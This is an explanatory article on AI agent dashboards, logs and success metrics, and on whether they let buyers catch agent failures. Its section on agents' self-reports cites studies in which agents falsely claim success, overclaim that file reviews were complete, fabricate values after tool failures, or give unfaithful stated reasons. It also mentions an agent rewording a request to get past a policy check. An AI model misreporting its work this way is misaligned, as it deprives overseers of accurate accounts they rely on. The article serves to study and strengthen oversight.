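# Do AI transparency dashboards give customers real oversight or false reassurance?

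## What do AI agent dashboards show buyers, and what would count as oversight?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, databases and email. Vendors sell agents or the software for managing them, and buyers are the organisations that use the agents. Most large vendors also supply a dashboard that shows how much people use the agents, how often errors occur, how good the answers are, which agents look risky and what each agent did. For many tasks, the dashboard is the buyer's main view of work that no employee watched. Vendors offer it as transparency, but oversight also requires the ability to notice a failure, understand it and stop or correct it in time.

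An online shop might buy an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the email, finds the order in the database, checks it against the shop's refund policy, calls the payment provider to send the money back, writes a reply and marks the case closed. That sequence, from instruction to final report, is one run. During the run, the software around the agent writes log entries (payment tool called, status OK), and the payment provider writes its own. The dashboard software assembles such entries into a trace, a step-by-step account that a reviewer can open, often with the agent's stated reasons. The provider's ledger is the system of record for what happened to the money, and the shop can check it without relying on the agent's report.

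Suppose the customer has two orders, and the agent refunds a £400 coffee machine instead of the kettle. The payment goes through, the status is OK, the reply is polite, and the customer doesn't complain. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that triggers no error message or alert. Or suppose the agent, told to keep the queue short, starts approving refunds that the policy forbids because approval closes a case fastest. That would be misaligned behaviour, because the agent is pursuing its goal by means the buyer did not permit. Both would look like good work on most dashboards.

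### Six kinds of displayed quantity

Vendors' documentation lists dozens of cards and columns. Nearly all of them fall into six kinds: usage, technical health, outcome scores, risk flags, configuration and ownership, and traces.

AI agent dashboards most commonly show usage figures. Snowflake's *AI Governance*, the documentation for a dashboard from the data-warehouse company, lists active users, billed credits and invocations (the number of times someone called an agent) over the last 7, 30 or 90 days. The wrong £400 refund adds one invocation, as a correct refund would. Technical health figures cover crashes, delays and rejected requests. AWS's *Agent details*, part of the manual for Amazon's monitoring service, defines "server errors" as system failures during a request and "client errors" as invalid requests. The refund was a valid request that the server handled without failing, so it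 adds to neither count.

Vendors use outcome scores to try to measure whether the work came out right. Salesforce shows deflection (cases that never reached a human employee) and abandonment, and its training page *investigate agent sessions and intents* describes a coloured badge that rates a response's quality as high or low. Risk flags mostly concern security. Microsoft counts "agents at risk" by pooling high-severity warnings from its identity, threat-detection and data-protection products, and Snowflake lists agents whose tool calls touch sensitive data. An agent that used its own valid permissions to refund the wrong order would not obviously trigger such a flag.

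Configuration and ownership records show who is responsible for an agent, which tools it can use and who last changed it. They help most after someone has found a failure. For example, if the refund limit changed on Tuesday and the odd refunds began on Wednesday, Snowflake's changelog will show who altered the agent. Of the six kinds of record, only traces would show the £400 itself, and only if the log is complete. A reviewer would still have to open that run among thousands and realise that the customer had meant the kettle.

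### Microsoft Agent 365

Agent 365 is Microsoft's product for managing all of an organisation's agents. Buyers had registered more than 50 million agents with it by November 2026, six months after launch, according to Microsoft (2026). Its front page is the Agent Overview in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. When Microsoft introduced the page, it quoted administrators who could not tell what agents they had, whether the agents were helping or what needed attention, and wrote that the overview "solves exactly that".

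In April 2026, the headline figures were the number of registered agents, active users, total sessions, agent runtime and an "exception rate". Microsoft defined the exception rate as the share of the past month's sessions that "completed without errors, meaning the agent finished the intended task".

Microsoft's definition of "exception rate" reverses the term's usual meaning. Under the definition, a rate of 2% would mean that 98% of sessions had gone wrong. A reader would expect 2% to be a good result, because an exception in software is an error. This was probably a drafting slip. Two months later, Microsoft used the term in its usual sense on a page about its Agent Map, a visual inventory of agents, where a filter labelled "has exceptions" covers any rate above zero.

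Correcting the name would not fix the more serious fault, which is treating "no errors" as proof that a session "finished the intended task". Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 sessions. Software errors break 100 of them, and another 200 end with the wrong refund but no error. By the April definition, 99% of sessions finished the intended task, but only 97% actually did. If engineers then fix every software error, the reported figure rises to 100%, even though 200 sessions still end with the wrong refund.

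By June 2026 Microsoft had rewritten the page. The headline figures no longer include the exception rate or the session total. They now show registered agents, active users, run-time and the outside platforms that the registry has scanned. The page lists counts below them of agents at risk, agents without owners, agents awaiting approval and agents with exceptions, meaning agents "with errors in their conversations". Microsoft also removed the claim about finished tasks, which is an improvement. But the count of agents with exceptions doesn't reflect how often each agent fails, so an agent with one error in 10,000 sessions counts the same as one with errors in half its sessions.

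To tell those two apart, an administrator has to open each agent's Activity tab. Wombatech's copy of Microsoft's *Understand agent details in Microsoft 365 admin center* defines "exceptions" on that tab as sessions that had an error, and says a new session begins after 30 minutes of inactivity. Sessions don't correspond one-to-one with runs. For agents that people reach through Outlook, Microsoft counts everything in one email thread as a single session, so a thread in which the agent tried three refunds and hit two errors would count as one session with an exception. Microsoft presents run-time as hours worked, but it also includes the hours an agent spends stuck repeating a failed search.

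The figures leave out some agents. In April, the usage and exception figures covered agents from three of Microsoft's building tools, plus any agent that developers had connected through its observability kit. In June, the Activity tab covered only agents from those three tools. The Agent Map has a separate card for "unmanaged agents", which run outside Agent 365 and without its observability, but it shows administrators little more than how many of them the system knows about. The map's usage filters work only for organisations with up to 4,000 agents, according to one note on the page, or 4,000 users, according to another. Microsoft's *agent 365 integration* page says that some types of agent from Foundry, its platform for professional developers, lack some integration features, including activity data.

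In November 2026 Microsoft was extending its registry and identity system to agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Databricks, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Data on what those agents did, and whether they succeeded, appears only for the platforms that support it. Pozin and Baroudi (2026), in *What’s New in Agent 365*, had already warned in a footnote that some agents supply only a subset of the registry's fields. Security monitoring covers more agents than the activity figures do. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, lists Foundry agents and coding agents on employees' own machines among those it can detect threats from. So a buyer may be watching an agent for attacks without counting its errors, and an empty exceptions column can mean either no errors or no data. The buyer often cannot collect the missing data. When another company runs the agent,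 "you can't instrument the platform's internal code yourself" (Microsoft, *Agent observability in Azure Monitor at Ignite 2026*, 2026), so the buyer depends on what the provider chooses to expose.

Traces have a different coverage problem, because the person monitoring the agents may not have access to the traces. In Microsoft 365 Copilot's activity view, people can see their own interactions with an agent, but administrators don't get detailed timelines. For agents that work through Outlook and Teams, only the agent's manager can follow its actions in a Teams tab. Pozin and Baroudi describe tools that let legal and security staff search agents' conversations, and the documents the agents opened, across the organisation, but someone must first have a reason to search.

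### Salesforce and Snowflake

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform widely aimed at customer service, the kind of work a refund agent would do. In November 2025 it launched observability tools for the platform: analytics for performance trends, optimisation for reading individual sessions, and health monitoring for errors, delays and escalations. The tools draw on a detailed record of user inputs, agent responses, reasoning steps, language model calls and guardrail checks.

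The launch announcement also quotes pilot customers, whose praise is mostly about confidence. An executive at 1-800Accountant, which expected agents to handle 90% of incoming service requests on their own, spoke of "full visibility into every agent interaction". Engine, which receives more than 530,000 customer inquiries a year, said the insight "builds trust across our teams" and allowed it to expand its use of agents. Reddit reported deflecting 46% of support cases. None of these customers said how many wrong outcomes the tools had helped them catch.

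By mid-2026 the company itself had become more critical of such figures. Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* concedes that deflection, escalation and abandonment rates typically rest on proxy signals. For example, a customer who types "thank you" might count as a deflection whether or not the agent solved the problem. Salesforce's remedy is to have a language model read the whole session and judge the outcome, using a prompt that the buyer can inspect and rewrite. The shop could therefore define success as a refund that matches the item the customer complained about, which is a better measure than whether the customer left. It would still need to test how often the model judges this correctly from a transcript. The rebuilt dashboard comes free with Agentforce, but Salesforce still charges for bringing in outside data. A shop that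 keeps its payment ledger elsewhere would need to bring that data in to compare the agent's account with the ledger.

Snowflake's page, still a preview in November 2026, is the most modest of the three. It covers usage, access to sensitive data, missing governance tags and configuration changes, and its cards include no success or error rate. Snowflake sends users to a separate monitoring screen for a single agent's conversations and traces. A buyer can't tell from the governance page whether an agent's work was correct, but none of the figures there suggest that it was.

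| Display | Agents it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, usage and exception figures on the Overview (April 2026) | Agent Builder, SharePoint and Agents Toolkit agents, plus those using the observability kit | Agents from any other tool, Copilot Studio and Foundry included, unless connected through the kit |
| Microsoft, Activity tab (June 2026) | Agent Builder, SharePoint and Agents Toolkit agents | Every other type |
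| Salesforce, Agentforce Observability (mid-2026) | Agentforce sessions | Agents from elsewhere, which need a separate product, MuleSoft Agent Fabric |
| Snowflake, AI Governance (November 2026) | Cortex Code, its coding assistant, and Cortex Agents | Agents on other platforms; success and error figures for any agent |

### From record to intervention

A dashboard can help with the £400 refund only if a system records the failure, a flag or figure singles it out, and a person notices it, understands what went wrong, and stops or reverses the payment while the money can still be recovered. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the chance of catching a failure is the product of the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have.

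Some made-up but not outlandish numbers show the effect. Let the log capture 90% of failures, let a flag fire on half of those, let a busy employee notice 40% of the flags that matter, and let 70% of the noticed failures end with someone understanding and stopping them in time. Then

$$P(\text{caught}) = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.126,$$

or about 13%. The buyer has a record of nine failures in ten and stops roughly one in eight.

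The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so it matters which factor a buyer spends money on. Perfect logging would raise the result only from 12.6% to 14%, while doubling the share of flags that people notice would raise it to about 25%. Employees can also come across failures that no flag marked, but they will find few unless the buyer makes an effort to check unflagged runs. Spot-checking 2% of those runs would add only about one percentage point, even if staff recognised every failure they saw.

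Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data Society, describe what the people at the end of this chain need. They name four conditions:

- Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- Observation means seeing and interpreting the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the final output.
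- Control is the power to direct the work, for instance by restricting tools and data or requiring confirmation before certain actions.
- Intervention means pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most effort into intervention and sometimes control, and least into knowledge and observation. This was partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. They call oversight "nominal" when it consists of a pause button, an approval prompt or a progress report without the conditions for acting on it.

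In their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly as a proxy for all of them. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. No error occurred and the number was right, but the same method would have failed with a less typical fly. The researchers could recognise the problem because they knew the laboratory's method (knowledge) and had a trace of the agent's work (observation), both of which an administrator looking at a column of passed tests would lack.

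Dashboards vary on the remaining two conditions. An Agent 365 administrator can block an agent for the whole organisation, which prevents further wrong refunds but doesn't undo earlier ones. Administrators have finer control over some security threats. Pozin and Baroudi describe a preview feature that can block a single suspicious email call while the agent is running. A refund to the wrong order isn't a security threat, so the shop would need its own rule to stop it, such as a hold on any payment above £100.

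### What a flag is worth, and what its absence is worth

Failures are usually rare, which makes flags harder to interpret than they seem. Suppose 2% of the refund agent's runs fail, and a flag fires on 60% of the failures and 5% of the good runs. In 10,000 runs, 120 of the 200 failures would raise a flag, but so would 490 of the 9,800 good runs.

| | Failed | Good | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
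| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 | 19.7% |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 | 0.85% |

A flagged run has about a 20% chance of being bad, so an employee who opens all 610 will find nothing wrong in about four out of five. The absence of a flag lowers the risk from 2% to 0.85%, but 80 of the 200 failures are among the unflagged runs.

That calculation assumes the flag is equally likely to fire on every type of failure, which it isn't. If the flag responds to software errors, the 120 failures it marks will be crashes and timeouts, and the 80 it misses will be wrong refunds. If it fires on 5% of runs with wrong refunds, just as it does on 5% of good runs, both show green 95% of the time, so by Bayes' rule a green display doesn't change the probability of a wrong refund. A run with a 2% chance of being a wrong refund before anyone looked at the display still has a 2% chance afterward. If the flag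 never fires on wrong refunds, a green display raises that chance slightly, to 2.1%.

Researchers often summarise a warning signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The flag above puts a random pair in the right order 57% of the time and ties 41% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.775. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are. If a buyer's agent failed in 20% of runs, three in four runs marked by this flag would be failures, compared with one in five in the example above, yet the AUROC would still be 0.775. A buyer therefore needs to know its own failure rate before it can use a vendor's AUROC to estimate how many false alarms to expect.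 An average across all failures can also hide an AUROC of 0.5 on the type of failure that does the buyer the most harm.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a system gives many runs an 80% chance of success and 80% of them succeed, it is calibrated at that level. A system can have either property without the other. A display that put "98% likely correct" beside every refund would be perfectly calibrated for this shop, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because identical scores don't help anyone choose which refund to check. If the display instead gave every good run 60% and every bad run 59%, it would rank them perfectly, but its percentages would be far from the actual success rates of 100% and 0%.

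A dashboard can also change how much the buyer checks by other means. For example, before the shop bought one, a clerk might have compared one refund in five with the original order before the money was sent and spotted every wrong one, catching 20% of all failures. If the shop keeps the clerk and adds a dashboard that catches 13% of failures through the chain described above, the two together catch about 30%, assuming they work independently. If the green display reassures the managers and they move the clerk to other work, the shop catches 13%, fewer than before it bought the dashboard. False reassurance is any rise in a buyer's confidence without a matching rise in the chance of catching failures, and in this example the same dashboard either causes it or improves oversight, depending on whether the clerk stays.

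## Do the logs record what the agent did?

The refund example assumed that the log captures 90% of failures. Buyers seldom know their own figure, because a log contains no list of what it missed. Logs can also go wrong in other ways, and a safeguard against one fault often does nothing about the rest. Four properties are worth keeping apart:

- A log is complete if it has an entry for every action the agent took.
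- It is accurate if each entry matches the effect of the action.
- It has integrity if nobody has changed or removed entries since the software wrote them.
- Its explanations are true if the reason beside each action is the one that led the agent to take it.

Suppose the agent refunds £400 for the coffee machine because that order came first in the customer's list, then sends a polite reply. Each of these four logs of the refund and the reply has only one of the four properties.

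| Log | Contents | Complete | Accurate | Unaltered | True reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £40 refund, which an employee edited from £400; reply sent; reason "order matched the email" | Yes | No | No | No |
| B | £400 refund; no reply, because an employee deleted the entry; reason "order matched the email" | No | Yes | No | No |
| C | £40 refund, as the software first wrote it; no reply, because the software missed it; reason "order matched the email" | No | No | Yes | No |
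| D | £40 refund, which an employee edited from £400; no reply, because an employee deleted the entry; reason "first order in the list" | No | No | No | Yes |

Only log C would pass a check for tampering, although it has the wrong amount, a false reason and no reply.

### Hash chains and missing entries

The usual check for tampering is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single digit of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format for agents, sets out the steps:

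1. The software writes the first record of a session, which contains no fingerprint because nothing came before it.
2. It computes the fingerprint of that whole record and stores it inside the second record.
3. It repeats this for every later record, so that each one holds the fingerprint of the record before it.
4. A checker later recomputes every fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.

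If $r_n$ is the $n$th record, $p_n$ the fingerprint stored inside it and $H$ the hash function, then

$$p_n = H(r_{n-1}).$$

Suppose a log holds three records, an order lookup, a £400 refund and a reply, and each contains the fingerprint of the record before it. If an employee changes £400 to £40, the refund record's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one in the reply record. Deleting the refund record also causes a mismatch, because the reply record still contains the refund's fingerprint but now follows the lookup. But if the logging software had never received the refund event, it would have put the lookup's fingerprint in the reply record, and every comparison would succeed.

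A chain also gives limited protection against deliberate editing. Someone can change the last record without detection because no later record holds its fingerprint, and anyone who controls the whole file can change an earlier entry and recompute all the fingerprints after it. Digital signatures help if the editor doesn't have the key. Regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outside party also helps, but neither measure recovers events that the software never captured.

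*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. The paper also distinguishes proving a violation from proving compliance. One authenticated entry can prove that the agent broke a refund limit, but to show that it never did, the shop needs an independent record in which any such refund would have appeared.

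Audit logs in widely used products have had missing entries. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, describes finding on 4 July 2025 that the audit log omitted some file accesses by Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft rated the fault "important" and completed a fix on 17 August, but told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. A test in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) then found the file details where they should be. According to heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, another security specialist, Michael Bargury, had already raised the problem at a conference in August 2024. Customers could therefore have had gaps in their logs for a year or more without hearing about them from Microsoft.

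Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a separate gap in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build agents. Datadog changed a test agent and searched the log a day later. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged had left no entry. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in later tests, changes to an agent's sign-in settings and to the logging of its activity, including conversations, again went unlogged some or all of the time. A customer therefore could not rely on the log to show that someone had turned off activity logging. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

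Datadog found the gap because its researchers knew what they had done and went looking for the entries. Any buyer can do the same, though it will only find gaps in the kinds of action it thinks to try. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) takes up the harder problem of counting actions that nobody knows about, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one log lists 80 refunds, a second lists 60, and 48 appear in both. The first log caught 48 of the second log's 60, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all refunds, the total is

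$$\hat{N} = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100.$$

The two logs list 92 different refunds between them, so about eight are missing from both.

The estimate depends on the logs losing records independently. If one outage makes both logs lose the same records, the remaining records overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. In the paper's tests, ranges calculated from two telemetry logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The missing actions could be counted only with a record of what the agent's actions had left behind in the systems it changed.

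### Commands and effects

A log can have an entry for every event and still mislead if the entries describe commands and readers take them for effects. An indicator light misled operators in this way during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a relief valve opened as designed when pressure rose, then failed to close. The light showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, not the valve's actual position. The operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

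The operators also cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because they thought the system was filling up. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage without that cut, even with the valve stuck open. The plant had installed the light after the same kind of valve failure a year earlier, so it was meant to give the operators a better view.

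The light correctly showed the signal, but the operators took it to show the state of the valve. A log entry that reads "Payment tool called, status OK" can be misread in the same way. It usually means that the payment provider's software accepted a request. It doesn't confirm that the money left the shop's account, which can be checked later in the provider's ledger, or that the payment was for the right item, which has to be checked against the customer's email.

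The plant had two other recorders. One was an alarm printer, which ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing information. The other was a data recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed, though the regulator had not required one. This recorder didn't depend on the equipment that was failing. It didn't help the operators during the accident, but it preserved much of what investigators later needed.

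### What "Auditable Agents" finds missing

Nian, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that most deployed agents leave too little evidence to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Records often omit retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. In one of their examples, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits the agent's first attempt, which a policy check blocked, and the reworded version that a person then approved. An auditor with this log can't tell an ordinary email from one that got around the check.

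Missing fields are as damaging as missing events. If an entry shows that the agent called a database but not what it requested or received, nobody can reconstruct the action from the log. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, no one can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above £100, but the log has no approval field. However many refunds the shop logs, it can't use the log to check whether any of those above £100 were approved.

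The researchers' main remedy is a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Before each call runs, the checkpoint allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and it writes a signed record of the decision. In tests of their own version, the checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks they had prepared and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It could not recover the full chain of responsibility when one agent had delegated work to another.

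They also propose an "Auditability Card", a short disclosure for vendors and developers to complete. It covers which actions and phases the system records, which rules someone could check from the record, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the entries, and what happens if logs go missing. When they filled in the card for their own checkpoint, they reported that it had no built-in way to recover missing logs.

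The paper's reasoning about fields is stronger than its measurements. To show how poor current records are, Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. These are flaws such as tools that accept unchecked input, so they are only indirect evidence of how much is missing from the logs. The team acknowledges that all its evidence comes from its own tools, that it examined no commercial systems, and that it has not fully audited any deployed agent.

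### Agents' reports of their own work

A trace usually ends with the agent's own account of what it achieved. This account is the easiest part to read, and it may be the only part a busy employee reads.

One developer tested these accounts by running a browser agent 160 times, 20 for each combination of two models and four tasks. After every run, separate software compared the web page with a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and kept from the agent. The agent failed but reported success in 91 runs, and ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion in five more. It never reported that it had failed. In a separate condition, the developer cut off the login session partway through the task, and the login page reappeared. One of the models did report that problem, in 18 of 20 runs.

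One developer wrote the software, ran it and interpreted the results, and nobody else has repeated the test. The developer had already found five measurement errors in the software. Both models passed the login task every time and failed two of the other tasks almost every time, so the total depends heavily on the choice of tasks and perhaps on how strictly the developer defined success. A third model's rate of silent failure on the login task ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions with nearly identical settings. The experiment is good evidence that such reports can be worthless on some tasks, but the rate won't carry over to a buyer's agent.

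Larger studies find the same tendency. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,730 failed runs on a benchmark of simulated customer service. Depending on the model, the agent claimed success in between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (a Qwen model) of its failed runs. The rate was 48% in retail tasks, which are the closest to the refund shop, and 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. The customer's ability to check may explain some of that difference, but telecom tasks differ from retail ones in other ways too.

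More recent models still do this when they work in their vendors' own software. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review and compared each agent's final report with the record of the files it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. The tool records were good enough to expose the false claims, but someone had to compare them with the reports.

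In everyday use the problem is less extreme but still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. A report with a false claim can still describe genuine edits and passing tests, so the 37% figure does not measure how much of the work was bad. The team also built an automatic checker that compares a report with the earlier records, and it scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. Such a checker could catch many false reports, but it would be limited by any gaps in those records.

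The developer's exception, in which an obvious failure produced an honest report, has some support. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent told the user when its tools were made to return unusable results. When the tool returned an error status, the model never invented a value or gave a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but the value was blank, the model did one or the other 45.3% of the time. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. But *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that, across six models given baseline instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success even after a visible tool failure.

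Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the model's instructions, requiring it to state whether retrieval had worked before it answered, and the overall rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A buyer that controls its agent's instructions could add such a sentence in minutes. It could also change its own tools so that an empty result returns an error instead of "ok", which would improve both the agent's report and the log.

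### Stated reasons

The fourth property is the hardest to check because nobody can look up an agent's real reason, so researchers test it indirectly. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, whose rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

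The models acknowledged some influences less often than others. When the hint was an opinion the model might echo, they acknowledged it about 54% of the time. Similarly, an agent might approve a refund because the customer sounded certain but cite the returns policy in its trace. Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a dashboard that showed only the answers would omit most of them. These percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

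Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model depends on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed, and found that the reasoning's influence varies with the difficulty of the task. If so, the explanation beside a routine refund may deserve less trust than one from a long investigation through dozens of documents. Most of this evidence comes from test questions rather than agents at work, and training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does.

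Even a true observation may not explain an action. In one of the solo developer's runs, the agent logged in to a website and correctly gave this reason for its next step: "Logout link is present, indicating a successful login." It then clicked the link, logged itself out and reported success. A reviewer who read only the reasons would have found nothing wrong.

### Which entries a buyer can rely on

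There is little agreement yet on what an agent's log should contain. Sharif posted the *Agent Audit Trail* format on 29 March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that develops internet standards. Drafts lapse after six months unless updated, and that version expired on 29 September 2026. The format would require every record to include the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the previous record's fingerprint, partly to help companies meet the logging duties in the EU's AI Act.

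The format protects privacy by storing fingerprints of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the contents. The shop could use a fingerprint to confirm that a saved copy of the refund request was genuine, but it couldn't read "£400" from the record. Without a saved copy, the fingerprint would be of little use. The outcome "success" means that the action completed as intended, but the format doesn't require evidence of this from the system the agent changed.

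In *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, Khare suggests that displays label each important fact with a status such as observed, inferred, missing or redacted. "Test suite passed" could come from a recorded result from the test program or from the agent's own summary, and most displays would show the two identically. Khare built AgentTrace, an open-source tool for recording coding agents, but it does not yet have a single measure of how good a session's evidence is.

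Until vendors supply such labels, a buyer can rank entries by who wrote them:

1. The system of record, such as the payment provider's ledger, shows the effect of an action and doesn't depend on the agent's account.
2. A checkpoint that the agent cannot bypass or edit shows what the agent asked its tools to do, including requests that failed.
3. The software that runs the agent can record much more detail, but it may miss its own failures.
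4. The agent's final report and stated reasons are useful for deciding where to look, and need support from one of the other sources.

The ranking assumes that the sources are separate. In the Copilot case, Microsoft ran the assistant, the file store and the audit log, so customers could not treat the log as an outside check on the assistant. The system of record is also incomplete. If the refund agent uses an employee's login, the ledger may not distinguish its refunds from the employee's. A ledger also doesn't show when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, and may not show when it reads a confidential file. For those actions the buyer has to rely on a checkpoint or the agent's software.

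## Do success rates and quality scores show whether the work was right?

Few buyers have time to check every refund against the payment ledger, so most judge an agent by a few rates at the top of the dashboard. Each rate's meaning depends on what the vendor counts in the numerator and the denominator. Vendors publish these rules in help pages and billing terms, and the rules differ enough that the same month's work could score anywhere from 30% to 80%.

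### Completed calls and error-free sessions

Microsoft's Copilot Studio shows success rates for the tools an agent uses and the other agents it calls. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* defines the rate for other agents as the share of calls that completed successfully, and the rate for tools as the share of called tools that the agent used successfully. The wrong £400 refund counts as a success because the payment call completed. In April 2026, Microsoft also displayed an "exception rate", the share of sessions without a software error, which has the same weakness.

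### Customers who leave without replying

In customer service, dashboards usually lead with a resolution rate (the share of conversations the AI agent settled without human help) or a containment rate (the share no human had to join). Many customers leave without saying whether the answer helped, so the resolution rate depends heavily on how the vendor counts those conversations.

Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation it counts as resolved by its AI agent, Fin. A resolution is "confirmed" when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" when the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer. Intercom charges even if the customer left in frustration, unless Fin detected the frustration and handed the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more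 help, but the resolution would still count if the customer phoned the shop instead. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says the charge applies only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, which contradicts Intercom's own rules.

Microsoft has a similar category, "resolved implied". For agents that use generative AI to plan their steps, it covers any session that times out while no plan is waiting for the user's input. Even "resolved confirmed" doesn't always come from the customer, because a developer can write a tool that sets that outcome.

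Zendesk, another customer-service company, adds an AI check. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, after 72 hours of inactivity in a conversation with a standard messaging agent, a model confirms that the reply was relevant, though a relevant reply can still be wrong. For advanced messaging agents, a language model reads the conversation, by default two hours after the first message, and judges whether the agent met the request. A customer waiting for a refund to reach their bank account would not know by then whether it had.

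Fin's rules and Microsoft's both treat silence after a question differently from silence after an answer. If the customer leaves after a clarifying question, Fin records no resolution, and Microsoft would normally class the session as abandoned. This favours guessing, because if the refund agent asks which of two orders arrived broken and the customer gets distracted, the case counts as unresolved, whereas it counts as resolved if the agent guesses the coffee machine and the customer says nothing.

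### One month, six rates

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month, and staff then check all of them against the emails and the ledger.

| How the conversation ended | Conversations | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed that the answer helped | 300 | 280 | 20 |
| Customer left silently after an answer | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Customer left after a clarifying question | 100 | – | – |
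| A person took over | 200 | – | – |

The agent gave the right answer in 580 conversations, or 58%. To apply Zendesk's rules, we assume that its AI check passes 90% of the right answers (522) and half of the wrong ones (60), and that unanswered questions don't count as resolutions.

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the customer | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Right outcome, from the hand check | 580 / 1,000 | 58% |
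| Zendesk before 18 May 2026: "verified" | 582 / 1,000 | 58.2% |
| Zendesk since then: "verified" plus "contained" | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Fin: confirmed or assumed | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| No person joined | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |

The verified rate is almost exactly right only because the check passed about as many wrong answers (60) as it rejected right ones (58). The shop could trust this month's total and still not know which refunds to reverse.

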